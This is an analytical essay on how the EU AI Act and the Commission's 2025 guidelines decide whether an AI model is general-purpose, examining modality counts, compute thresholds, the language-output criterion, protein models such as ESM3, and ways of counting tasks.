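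Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks, many of them similar. They consisted of 596 control tasks, such as games and robot movements, and 8 datasets of text or of images with text. Of the control tasks, 254 came from a single simulated 3D environment and 79 from Atari games.

Gato's competence was also uneven. Reed and colleagues report that it scored more than half as well as an expert, on a scale where random play scores zero, in over 450 of 604 tasks, though the total should be 595 because the measure applied only to simulated control tasks. Gato matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, while a version of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44. On the real robot, its success rate at stacking unfamiliar blocks was 24.5 percent for one group of shapes and 66.5 percent for another. In conversation, its replies were often superficial or wrong. Counting modalities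 would still rank Gato above GPT-3, which handled only text but was far better at using it.

Combining the modalities in one network helped less than DeepMind had hoped. Reed and colleagues trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of data, then taught each one new tasks. Earlier training on only text and images gave no benefit on one task without images and worsened performance on another, but it helped with a navigation task that used realistic images. On an Atari boxing game, a network with no earlier training seemed to do best. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated agents, concluded that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework".

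Gato's modalities suggest that it is general-purpose, but its training compute suggests that it is not. The training run had 1 million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 5.2 × 10^11 tokens. The 6ND formula gives 6 × 1.2 × 10^9 × 5.2 × 10^11, or roughly 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a twentieth of the Commission's threshold. Gato does meet the recital's figure of a billion parameters. Compute is probably the better guide here, since the Act requires competence as well as range.

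*Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes Gato as the agent trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. Training such agents from scratch takes a lot of computation, so researchers now often start with an existing multimodal model. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) presents GEA, an agent built this way that turns images and written instructions into actions. It can move objects, navigate, play video games and operate a computer screen. In a simulated test where a robot had to go to an object and pick it up, GEA succeeded 83 percent of the time in scenes it had not seen before. Magma, a 2025 model described in *OmniActor* (2025), also works with both computer screens and robots, and its developers added video to its training.

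When Magma controls a robot, it has two input modalities, images and text, and one output modality, actions. A parcel-sorting arm that also takes images but responds only to the written commands "left" and "right" has the same count. The two differ in how many instructions they can follow and how many kinds of action they can take, which a modality count doesn't measure.

Actions are also hard to classify as an output. An agent that operates a computer can write an email by pressing keys, so its actions can produce text. The Commission's criterion does not mention actions, so a model that controls a robot would meet it only if it could also generate language, images or video in the ways the criterion specifies. Otherwise, a broadly capable robot model would have to qualify under the exception for general models that fail the criterion.

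### Comparison with training compute

Modalities are even easier than compute to establish early and to verify. Heim and Koessler favour compute partly because it has these two advantages. Developers choose a model's modalities when they design it, before they know how long training will take. An outsider with access to the model can check most of them in minutes by submitting a picture or a recording and looking at what comes back. Checking compute requires records from the developer or its cloud provider.

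The number of modalities is easier to manipulate than training compute. A developer can lower the count by disabling image input or by splitting one model into two that pass text to each other. These changes may not affect what the model can do with text, whereas cutting training compute risks making the model worse. The count can also rise without any real gain in range, as when a developer attaches an encoder that the model uses for only one purpose. If a provider disables a modality, the AI Office would have to decide whether to count what the model can do or what the provider lets customers do. The Act's word "capable" favours the first reading, but an outsider who tests only the public version would miss the disabled modality.

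The criterion is also becoming less informative. Burden and colleagues noted in 2025 that most commercial frontier models already took in and produced text, images and audio. A test of generality does not need to rank these models, but it must separate them from narrow ones, which can now have as many modalities. A company can build a narrow product on a multimodal model and keep all its inputs and outputs, or attach encoders to a small model at modest cost. If a regulator required three modalities, many such products would pass, while a text-only model that could draft contracts, write software and tutor students in chemistry would fail.

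## The ability to generate language as the test in EU guidance

The European Commission does not count modalities but names the outputs that matter. Under the indicative criterion in its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP.
- It can generate language (as text or audio), text-to-image or text-to-video.

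The Commission counts computer code as text and speech as audio. A model needs to generate only one of the listed outputs, and further modalities make no difference. A text-only model can therefore pass, while a security model that takes in video, audio and radar but can only raise an alarm fails, however much compute its developer used.

The European Commission has sometimes described the rule more simply. Its short notice *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued the same day as the guidelines, gives the two conditions without mentioning any exceptions. An announcement from 1 August 2025, reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, gives the second condition as generating language and omits images and video. In its FAQ, however, the Commission cautions that the criterion is "not an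 absolute rule".

The July 2025 text still appears to be current. As of April 2026, the European Commission's main web page on the subject, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentioned no revision. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience, court rulings or changes in technology make it necessary, and it may then amend or withdraw them. It has little enforcement experience to draw on so far, since its enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

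### How the criterion changed between April and July 2025

The first version of the test appeared in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working paper that opened for comment on 22 April 2025. The office proposed to presume that a model that could generate text or images was general-purpose if its training compute exceeded 10^22 FLOP, and was not if its compute was below that threshold. Evidence could overturn either presumption.

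The Commission raised the compute threshold tenfold and rewrote the list of outputs. It replaced "text" with "language", which brought in speech. It also replaced "images" with "text-to-image" and added text-to-video.

The change to "language" solved a problem that the AI Office's working paper had illustrated with a model trained only on speech, using 10^23 FLOP. The model performed about as well as text models on a similar range of tasks, but it generated neither text nor images, so the presumption did not apply. The office had to rely on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) to classify it as general-purpose. With slightly more compute, the same model would meet the final criterion without any tests.

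The guidance on computer code became less clear. In April, the AI Office suggested that the developer of a model trained only on code could rebut the presumption, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit this example and specify that text includes code. A code-only model trained with enough compute therefore meets the criterion, but the Commission does not say whether it would still exclude the model as too narrow. The April position is open to doubt, because a model that writes working programs can help people analyse a survey, simulate an epidemic or run a shop's accounts, which could be counted as one task or several.

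The Commission also stopped calling the rule a presumption. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes the earlier version as a "rebuttable presumption" and the later one as an indicative threshold. Bird & Bird, another law firm, writes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the final conditions still "act as a rebuttable presumption". That is a fair description of how the rule works in practice, but the new wording implies less legal force, which suits a document that does not bind providers.

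It is hard to tell which of these changes came from respondents' objections. The European Commission reports that it received input from hundreds of stakeholders, but the guidelines do not summarise that input. The Commission also showed a version to the member states on 30 June 2025 and took advice from experts assembled by its Joint Research Centre. It explains only one change, the higher compute threshold. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, notes that fewer models are presumed to qualify than under the draft.

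### The argument that language makes a model general

The Commission argues that models trained to generate language can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It concludes that models that generate language can typically perform a wider range of tasks than other models. It cites no evidence for these claims, although some are easy to defend.

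Communication makes a model more general when people can ask for something in words and get a useful answer, because the same model can then explain a tax rule and draft a letter of complaint without further training. But a model can produce language without communicating in this sense. A transcription model only writes down what someone said, and a text-to-speech model only reads out the text it receives, so neither can answer a question. The Commission's claim is true of models trained on a broad range of text, but its criterion covers any model that outputs language.

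The claim about knowledge also depends on the training data. People have written about almost every subject, so a model that learns to predict varied text picks up a good deal of chemistry, law and cooking. It can also write notes during a long task and consult them later. A model trained only on shipping forecasts would generate language but contain very little knowledge. Models without language store knowledge too. A weather model captures a lot about how air moves, but its users can access that knowledge only through forecasts.

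A plausible mechanism supports the claim about reasoning. A language model produces one token at a time, each based on the earlier ones. It can therefore write out the intermediate steps of a problem and build on them, as a person does on scratch paper. This works for legal arguments as well as for algebra.

Some patients who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess, which suggests that much human reasoning does not depend on language. The Commission needs only the weaker claim that language helps a model reason about many subjects, which these findings do not refute. They do suggest that a model without language could reason well, and such a model would not meet the criterion.

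The comparison with other modalities is the most doubtful step. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, describe how training on large amounts of natural language has enabled models to do practical tasks from editing texts to diagnosing patients. They ask whether these advances came from language by coincidence or because there is something special about language.

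The link between language and generality may be partly coincidental, because developers have spent most of their largest training budgets on language, as Hooker's comparison showed. Nobody knows how general a video or robot model would be after the same investment, and the unexpected range of tasks Veo 3 can do is a reason to keep the question open.

There are also reasons to think language is special. A sentence can refer to things that no picture shows directly, such as a debt, a promise or an exception to a rule, and can specify a task that involves them. A video model can show the path through a maze, but it can hardly express a contract's termination clause except by drawing the words. The Commission's comparison is probably right for the models on the market when it wrote the guidelines, but whether it stays right depends partly on what developers choose to build.

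Even if all these claims are true, they support only the Commission's conclusion that language models typically perform a *wider* range of tasks than other models. Article 3(63) of the Act requires a *wide* range, regardless of how other models compare. A small language model might perform more tasks than any weather model and still perform too few to qualify. The compute threshold is supposed to exclude such models, but it measures how much training a model had rather than the range of tasks it can perform.

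The Commission's decision to treat text and speech as two forms of language is easier to justify. In people, the same areas of the brain respond to language whether it is spoken, written or signed. However, the criterion leaves out signing. A model that turned speech into video of sign language would generate language, but not as text or audio, and it would not be a text-to-video model either. This omission matters little while such models only translate, but it would matter if one could hold a conversation on any subject.

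### Why image and video generators qualify

The Commission also includes image and video generators among general-purpose models, although the argument from language does not explain why a model that produces only pictures should count. It acknowledges that these generators typically have fewer capabilities and uses than language models, but includes them because they can produce a wide range of visual outputs. Here it repeats the reasoning of Recital 99 that flexible content generation can serve many tasks.

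The case for including image generators therefore rests on what the legislators wrote. The recital offers only limited support, because it calls large generative models a "typical example" of general-purpose models, and some large generative models may still fall outside that category.

The recital also moves from varied content to varied tasks with little argument. Suppose a model can draw a suspension bridge, a human kidney and a cartoon cat. One could say that it performs three tasks, because an engineer, a medical publisher and a children's author could each use it, or that it performs only one, drawing what the user describes. The Commission takes the first view of image generators.

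The Commission takes a stricter view of music than of images. One of its examples is a model that generates songs, including lyrics, from text prompts. The Commission would not count this model as general-purpose if it does only music well, even though Recital 99 lists audio beside images and the model could produce lullabies, marches and advertising jingles. Pictures probably serve more purposes than songs, since people use them for diagrams, product designs and instructions as well as entertainment. But the Commission does not make that argument, and without it the two cases look very similar.

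The words "text-to" in the criterion mean that an image generator must respond to written descriptions, though it need not produce language. This would have been a good reason to change "images" to "text-to-image", but the Commission does not state it.

### The Commission's ten examples

The guidelines apply the criterion to ten imaginary models. Only the first is in scope.

| What the developer trained the model on or for | Training compute (FLOP) | Does it meet the criterion, according to the Commission? | Classification |
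|---|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely general-purpose |
| Text, but the model cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | Not general-purpose |
| Transcribing speech | 10^24 | Yes, it generates text | Excluded if narrow |
| Generating speech from text | 10^24 | Yes, it generates speech | Excluded if narrow |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes, it generates images | Excluded if narrow |
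| Filling in damaged or missing parts of images | 10^24 | Yes, it generates images | Excluded if narrow |
| Playing chess or video games | 10^24 | No, wrong outputs | Not general-purpose if narrow |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No, wrong outputs | Not general-purpose if narrow |
| Generating music from text prompts | 10^24 | Yes, it sings lyrics | Excluded if narrow |
| Generating sound effects | 10^24 | Yes, it generates poor-quality speech | Excluded if narrow |

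Chess and weather models have enough training compute but fail the output condition, so the Commission uses their narrowness only to confirm that they are not general-purpose. A protein model that outputs only amino-acid sequences also fails the output condition. Transcription models meet both the compute and output conditions, so they are excluded only because they are narrow.

The two image-processing examples do not fit the criterion as the Commission worded it. A model that sharpens photographs takes in an image and produces an image, so it is not a text-to-image model and should fail the second condition. The Commission still says it meets the criterion because it "can generate images". This reasoning was correct under the April draft, which counted any image output. The AI Office even specified at the time that its sharpening model could not generate images from text. Most likely, the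 Commission changed the criterion and kept the old reasoning.

The sharpening model falls outside the category under either reading, but the choice of reading could matter to its developer. If the model fails the criterion, the starting assumption is that the rules do not apply, whereas if it meets the criterion, the developer has to rely on an exception.

In the sound-effects example, the Commission counts the model as able to generate language even though its speech is too poor to stay consistent over a brief conversation. Such a model can't use language to communicate or reason in any useful way, so it meets the criterion but lacks the abilities that justify the criterion.

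In the music and sound-effects examples, the result also depends on incidental features. A music model meets the criterion if it generates singing but not if it produces only instrumental pieces, although few people would say that singing makes a model more general. As with the sharpening model, the Commission has to correct the result by looking at what else the model can do.

### What decides the case when the criterion is wrong

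The Commission allows exceptions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model is general-purpose despite failing the criterion if, again exceptionally, it has significant generality and can competently perform such a range of tasks.

Because of these two exceptions, the criterion cannot change a model's classification once someone has established whether the model has the generality and range of tasks that the Act requires. A model that has them is general-purpose even if it fails the criterion, and a model that lacks them is not general-purpose even if it meets the criterion.

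The criterion is still useful in practice, because usually nobody has established a model's range. It provides a provisional answer and shows who would need to justify a different one. For an ordinary chatbot model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the provisional answer is almost certainly correct, and the developer can skip a long assessment. A company with a large transcription model, however, would be wise to keep evidence that the model does little else. The guidelines set out a procedure for contesting a systemic-risk classification but none for contesting classification as a general-purpose model.

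*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary from the law firm DLA Piper published on Technology's Legal Edge, describes the arrangement differently, listing the ability to perform a wide range of tasks as a third condition beside compute and output. This is accurate for models that meet the first two conditions but not for those that fail them, since the Commission can classify a model as general-purpose based on its range of tasks alone.

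The final guidelines give no example of a model that fails the criterion but still counts as general-purpose. Their only example below the compute threshold is a model that the Commission has already assumed to be narrow. In April, the AI Office had given the example of a speech-only model, which qualified because benchmarks showed that it could do what text models do. The Commission no longer needed that example once it counted speech as language, and it did not replace it. A developer with a small but versatile model, or a robot model that can do many household jobs, therefore has no example to compare it with.

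The Commission's examples of narrow models are less helpful than they seem because it stipulates in each one that the model is narrow. It excludes the transcription model "if" the model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, but does not explain how a developer would determine this or how many further abilities would change the result. Technology's Legal Edge suggests that this vagueness may be deliberate, to leave room for rapid technical change.

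The AI Office considered using benchmarks to settle such questions but judged them "too immature" to base reliable criteria on. In the final text, the Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in the future and will keep looking for other measures that small companies could use easily.

A speech model trained with 10^24 FLOP might transcribe meetings, translate them into thirty languages, identify the speakers and write a summary. It generates language, so it meets the criterion. Its developer could argue that it performs one task, documenting meetings, while the AI Office could count four tasks, or more if it counted each language separately. Neither could use the guidelines to show that the other had counted wrongly.

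## Models that are general within one field: the case of protein design

Some scientific models perform many different tasks within one science, and the AI Act does not specify whether that counts as generality. ESM3, a family of protein design models, is a good test case. The company EvolutionaryScale introduced it in June 2024, and the research organisation Biohub now distributes it.

### What ESM3 takes in, produces and does

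A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Their order is the protein's sequence, the three-dimensional shape of the folded chain is its structure, and its biological role is its function. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain how the model ESM3 handles all three. They converted each kind of information into tokens, hid some of the tokens for each protein, and trained ESM3 to predict the hidden ones from the rest. Because they varied how much they hid, ESM3 learned both to fill small gaps and to generate whole proteins.

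Users can give the model part of a sequence, the positions of a few atoms, some keywords about function, or any mixture of these. ESM3 then fills in what is missing. Its main tasks are:

- predicting a protein's structure from its sequence;
- proposing a sequence that would fold into a given structure, known as inverse folding;
- labelling parts of a protein with keywords for their function;
- designing new proteins that meet a user's specification.

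In one test, Hayes and colleagues asked ESM3 to shorten a digestive enzyme from 223 amino acids to 150. Computer checks suggested that the shorter enzyme kept the arrangement of atoms that makes it work. The researchers did not make this enzyme in a laboratory, but they did make a new fluorescent protein. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' announcement, reports that this protein glows about as brightly as natural ones, although only 58 percent of its sequence matches the closest known protein.

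ESM3 also performs well by the standards of specialised models. In the supplement to the journal version of their paper, Hayes and colleagues (2025) test how well models predict recently determined protein structures, where a perfect score is 1. The largest ESM3 scored 0.880, between the specialised models ESMFold (0.861) and AlphaFold2 (0.903). After further training, it solved 65.5 percent of the problems in a design test that fixed the positions of certain atoms, compared with 47.6 percent for RFdiffusion, a specialised design model.

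### Parameters, compute and a misplaced figure

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) assesses ESM3 in detail against the Act and the Commission's guidelines. The paper focuses on ESM3-open, the smallest version, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. The larger versions are available only through an online service with safety filters.

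ESM3-open has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the one billion specified in Recital 98, and its developers trained it with self-supervision. Qureshi and colleagues reasonably take both facts as an argument for classifying the model as general-purpose.

Their treatment of compute contains an error. They write that even the smallest version exceeds the Commission's threshold by an order of magnitude, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. Hayes and colleagues report that figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", meaning the version with 98 billion parameters. The journal supplement gives separate figures for each size:

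| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ESM3-open) | 1.4 billion | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 times lower |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 4 times lower |
| Large | 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times higher |

The small model's figure matches the 6ND formula, which gives 6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 3.2 × 10^11, or about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. To use 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, a model of that size would have to train on about 127 trillion tokens, or 165 times the 771 billion unique tokens in the full ESM3 dataset.

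Qureshi and colleagues believed that ESM3-open met the compute condition and failed only on language. After the correction, it fails both conditions, as does the medium version. Only the large version exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and it was trained with about a tenth of the compute that triggers the systemic-risk presumption.

The three versions also show that training compute is a poor indicator of range. The large model took about 400 times as much compute to train as ESM3-open, yet Qureshi and colleagues note that all three have the same core functions. The extra compute made the model better at them. ESM3-open scored 0.801 on the structure test, and the large model scored 0.880. The gap was much wider on the atom-position test, where a 1.4-billion-parameter version solved only 18.8 percent of the problems after further training. The Act requires competence, so a regulator could reasonably count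 that result against the small model, but it would first have to decide how well a model must perform to be competent.

A newer protein model that anyone can download has passed the Commission's compute threshold. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* describes a model with 6 billion parameters, trained on 6.2 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 2.37 × 10^23 on the model card reproduced in AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*. (Biohub's announcement lists 1.26 × 10^22 for all three sizes of the model, which fits only the smallest.) ESM Cambrian used almost 90 times as much training compute as ESM3-open, but ESM3-open can do more by itself. The developers built ESM3 to generate proteins, whereas they built ESM Cambrian mainly to turn protein sequences into numerical representations that other software can use.

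### Modalities and the language of proteins

ESM3's developers count sequence, structure and function as three modalities. Their technical description lists seven inputs, four of which describe a protein's structure, including the coordinates of its atoms and how exposed each part is to the surrounding liquid. A regulator could therefore count three modalities, seven, or only one if all protein data belong together, but could not tell from any of these counts whether the model is general.

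The Commission's language condition gives a clearer answer. ESM3 cannot hold a conversation or write a sentence, so it does not generate language in the ordinary sense. Users can enter function keywords and the model can predict them, so Qureshi and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that it receives no human-language input at any stage. Hayes and colleagues started with a fixed vocabulary of 68,103 keywords, which are English terms that users can only use to describe proteins.

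Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that protein sequences are a language. Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, compares combinations of amino acids to words and sentences, and points out that the Commission never specifies *human* language. If the Commission accepted this argument, the largest version of ESM3 would meet both conditions of the indicative criterion. Hopkins correctly attributes the training compute of 10^24 FLOP to that version.

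This reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reasons for choosing language, which mention speech and the ability to communicate. Qureshi and colleagues take these as signs that the Commission means human language. Comparing protein sequences to words would also make the category too broad. Written chess moves have an alphabet and strict rules for combining symbols, but the Commission's hypothetical chess model fails the output condition. Even if protein sequences counted as language, ESM3-open would still fall below the compute threshold.

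### Whether protein tasks form a wide range

For ESM3-open, the only way into the category is the Commission's exception for general models that fail the indicative criterion.

Qureshi and colleagues list five tasks: generating new sequences, predicting structure, inverse folding, labelling protein function and designing proteins in repeated steps. They consider the model general because it can do all five with little retraining for each. They say the Act leaves open whether these tasks amount to a wide range.

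The number of tasks could easily be higher or lower, depending on how they are counted. A model that can predict any one of three kinds of information from any other performs six tasks, but all six concern the same molecule. Counting by purpose gives a larger number. Biohub suggests using ESM3 for medicine, biological research and clean energy, including to design an enzyme that breaks down plastic. A drug company and a recycling firm would regard their uses of the model as very different tasks, although both would be using it to design a protein.

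*A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* treats the wider ESM family as a foundation for many other applications. Biohub's examples of such applications include improving antibodies and predicting the clinical effects of mutations. In several cases, researchers trained an earlier ESM model further or fed its output into other software. These uses are good evidence that developers can build such a model into a variety of products, a separate requirement of the Act that Qureshi and colleagues consider plainly met, but they are weaker evidence of what ESM3 can do as released.

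Hopkins also argues that narrow models should qualify if they could do much more together than any of them alone, since one biological model's output can serve as another's input. But the Act classifies individual models, and a chain of models can be versatile even if each model does only one thing. Hopkins's reasoning would also make a transcription model general-purpose whenever someone connected it to a chatbot.

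### The claimed gap in EU guidance and four remedies

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. In their view, the legal definition is ambiguous about biological models, because Recital 98 supports including them while the examples in Recital 99 (text, audio, images and video) support excluding them. The Commission then resolved the ambiguity against biological models by making language central to its criterion. Only general-purpose models can fall into the systemic-risk tier, so ESM3's developers have no duty under that tier to assess and reduce biological risks.

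Moulange, Nelson and Wünn examined biological tools under the Act in January 2025, six months before the Commission's guidelines appeared. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the three concluded that the framework does not easily accommodate foundation models that specialise in one domain.

Qureshi and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that a model with no human language "plainly cannot" qualify under the guidelines. They infer this from the Commission's exclusion of a song generator that produces language but can do only a narrow set of tasks. Such a generator fails for lack of range, and a model without language might have enough range to qualify under the exception. Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss the exception, on which Hopkins bases a second route to covering biological models. Under the guidelines, the starting assumption is that ESM3 is excluded, but the Commission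 could still decide otherwise.

Qureshi and colleagues also cite Recital 110, which names biological risks, and Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences, as signs that the legislators were thinking about biology. These passages show concern about what a model could help people do, but not that the legislators regarded protein models as general-purpose, since a model that writes text can also raise biological risks and process biological sequences.

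The paper proposes four remedies, which the Commission and legislators could combine:

1. **Interpret the Act broadly.** The Commission could classify ESM3 as general-purpose directly under Article 3(63), then designate it as a systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b). This does not depend on compute, so it could work for ESM3-open. The Commission would still have to show that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

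2. **Revise the guidelines.** The Commission could drop the language condition, add an exemption from it, or introduce a test for generality within a specialised domain. With the compute figure corrected, dropping the condition would bring in only the largest ESM3. It would also bring in large chess and weather models, at least until their developers showed that they were narrow. A domain test could reach ESM3-open only if it also applied below 10^23 FLOP.

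3. **Amend the Act.** Legislators could allow the Commission to place a model in the systemic-risk tier without first classifying it as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues consider this robust but slow.

4. **Use other EU laws.** Candidates include export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and the proposed European Biotech Act. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would not address misuse within the EU.

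They consider designation the easiest short-term solution but would prefer to combine it with revised guidelines. Revised guidelines alone would achieve little for an open model. If the open-source exemption applied, ESM3-open's provider would only have to produce a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, neither of which would do much about biological risk.

### Breadth within a field or across fields

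On the opposing view, generality in the Act means breadth across fields, so a model confined to proteins is specialised however many protein tasks it performs. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, define such tools as "narrow but highly capable". They want the government to address the risks, so they have no obvious reason to understate the tools' importance.

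The Commission's examples also support this view, since it excludes song generators and weather models that do nothing else well. ESM3 is more versatile than a typical weather model because it can generate a sequence from a structure or a structure from a sequence. But its users can specify only tasks that involve proteins, while a text model's users can also ask about unrelated subjects such as rental contracts.

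The legal definition requires distinct tasks and does not mention fields. The boundaries of a field are also as flexible as those of a task. Protein design could be a field of its own, a branch of biology, or a set of techniques shared by medicine, agriculture and materials science. If a regulator required breadth across fields without defining a field, people would argue about how to count fields instead of how to count tasks.

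Hopkins argues that the Commission's reason for counting image generators as general-purpose, their flexible output, should cover biological models too. ESM3 can produce varied proteins for many purposes. It also predicts structures and labels functions, and these tasks differ more clearly from one another than drawing a bridge does from drawing a cat. The Commission can point out that Recital 99 names images and not proteins, which explains its choice legally but does not show that image generators are more general than biological models.

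For ESM3, the reading that requires breadth across fields is probably closer to what the legislators meant, given their examples and the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose". Accepting breadth within one field would also bring in many other scientific models. TerraMind, an Earth-observation model that performs several tasks, could qualify on similar grounds, so a regulator concerned about biology would also have to supervise models unrelated to it, such as those that map lakes.

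### Regulating the hazard directly

A regulator can act on the dangers of a specialised model without calling the model general. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a distinct policy response. Qureshi and colleagues' third and fourth remedies also avoid the question of generality, because neither requires deciding whether protein design is a wide range of tasks.

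Developers can reduce a model's possible hazards without making it much less general, as they did with ESM3-open. Before releasing it, they removed data related to viruses and some other proteins of concern, according to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Hayes and colleagues found that this made the model worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. Its main functions remained in place, so a test of generality would have shown little change.

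Researchers disagree about how large the hazard is. Peppin and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of biological risk from language models and specialised tools. They found the research immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. Qureshi and colleagues cite other researchers who think AI is highly likely to give substantial help to people seeking biological or chemical weapons. Qureshi and colleagues based their own assessment of ESM3 on subjective ratings drawn from its documentation, as they acknowledge, rather than on experiments. The review by Peppin and colleagues predates models such as ESMFold2, a structure predictor that Biohub built on ESM Cambrian and describes in *A world model of protein biology*. Biohub reports that it assessed the risks of that release beforehand, but under its own safety policy.

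The disagreement matters for deciding how strictly to regulate these models, but not for deciding whether they are general-purpose, because ESM3 would still perform the same tasks if new evidence showed that it was harmless.

The United States briefly had a rule based on the type of data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Risky Business*, a report from the non-profit NTI, notes that the second threshold was a thousand times lower. It happens to equal the one the Commission later chose for general-purpose models, but it applied whether or not a model was general. Sequences make up about 63 percent of the unique tokens in ESM3's full dataset, so the largest version would probably have counted as a biological model and exceeded the lower threshold.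 ESM3-open, with 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, would have fallen below it.

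## The range of tasks a model can do or learn

The disagreement about ESM3 depends on whether five protein tasks amount to a "wide range of distinct tasks". That phrase is undefined, but a regulator could try to apply it directly by finding out which tasks a model can do. Definitions outside the EU use the same idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI as AI that can do a variety of tasks rather than specialising in one function or domain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses similar wording.

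In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Uuk and colleagues compared four ways to judge a model's tasks. A regulator could count the tasks (quantity), measure how well the model does them (performance), see how easily it takes on new ones (adaptability), or look for abilities that appear only as models grow (emergence). They proposed counting a model as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any of the four, but they did not set the thresholds.

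### Counting tasks against an official list

The quantity approach needs a list of tasks and a minimum number of them that a system must be able to do. Moës, writing for the think tank The Future Society in 2022, suggested that the EU draw up an official list. According to Uuk and colleagues, a system would be general-purpose under this proposal if people could reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of the listed tasks, for example ten or more, "without substantial modification". Moës offered this only as a temporary definition and preferred one based on test scores.

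The EU has no list of tasks for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and the Commission considers a precise one unfeasible. Uuk and colleagues looked at existing lists that could be used instead. Two come from O\*NET, a US database that describes what people do in each occupation. Another is BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models to which many researchers contributed.

| List | Entries | Example of what it covers | Ten tasks as a share of the list |
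|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET task statements | 19,500 | Using design software in electrical engineering | 0.05% |
| O\*NET intermediate work activities | about 300 | Analysing data, coaching | 3.3% |
| BIG-bench | 213 | Identifying the legal moves in a chess position | 4.7% |

The model behind a modern chatbot would pass a cut-off of ten on any of these lists, but the choice of list matters for more limited models. The O\*NET task statements belong to particular occupations, so similar work can appear more than once. Uuk and colleagues point out that "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them count as two tasks. If the list also separated transcribing medical notes, court hearings and interviews, a model that only transcribes speech could pass several tasks, whereas it might pass one or two on the list of about 300 activities.

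BIG-bench has the opposite bias because its entries are written questions. A robot model that could cook, clean and repair furniture would pass none of them unless it also handled text. Uuk and colleagues mention a broader framework from the *AI Index Report*, an annual survey of the field, which also covers vision, speech and reinforcement learning. But that framework consists of categories of AI research, which a regulator would still have to turn into tasks.

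Any official list would also need permanent staff to update it, because new products create new tasks. Uuk and colleagues suggest that a general rule for telling tasks apart might work better, since it could cover tasks that nobody has listed yet. Such a rule would have to specify how much counts as one task.

### How finely to divide tasks

Consider a model that translates between all 24 official languages of the EU. A list with the entry "translating text" gives it one task. A list that treats Polish to Greek and Greek to Polish as different tasks gives it 552, because the model can start from any of 24 languages and finish in any of the other 23:

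24 × 23 = 552

Counting each pair of languages once, regardless of direction, gives 276 pairs. With a cut-off of ten tasks, the model counts as narrow under the first list and general under the other two. If each direction counts separately, even a model with four languages would pass, since 4 × 3 = 12.

There are reasons to count these translations as 552 tasks and reasons to count them as one. A company that needs a Finnish contract translated into Maltese can't use a model that only translates French into German, so the tasks are distinct to customers. But they all consist of expressing an existing text in another language. A model that can do only these tasks can't draft the contract, check it for errors or explain what it means.

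Researchers divide tests into tasks just as freely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, three times in one table: as an average over all 57, as a group of 26 and as a group of 30. This is harmless in a research paper, but under a law with a cut-off of ten tasks, MMLU could count as one task or as 57, several times the number needed to qualify.

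Before counting a model's tasks, one has to decide how to describe them, and the description affects how general the model seems. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. One could describe its use as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". "Social media" makes the model sound very general, but by that standard basic software for formatting or encrypting data would be even more general. "Next-token prediction" makes it sound extremely narrow, although chatbots also write essays and computer programs by predicting the next token.

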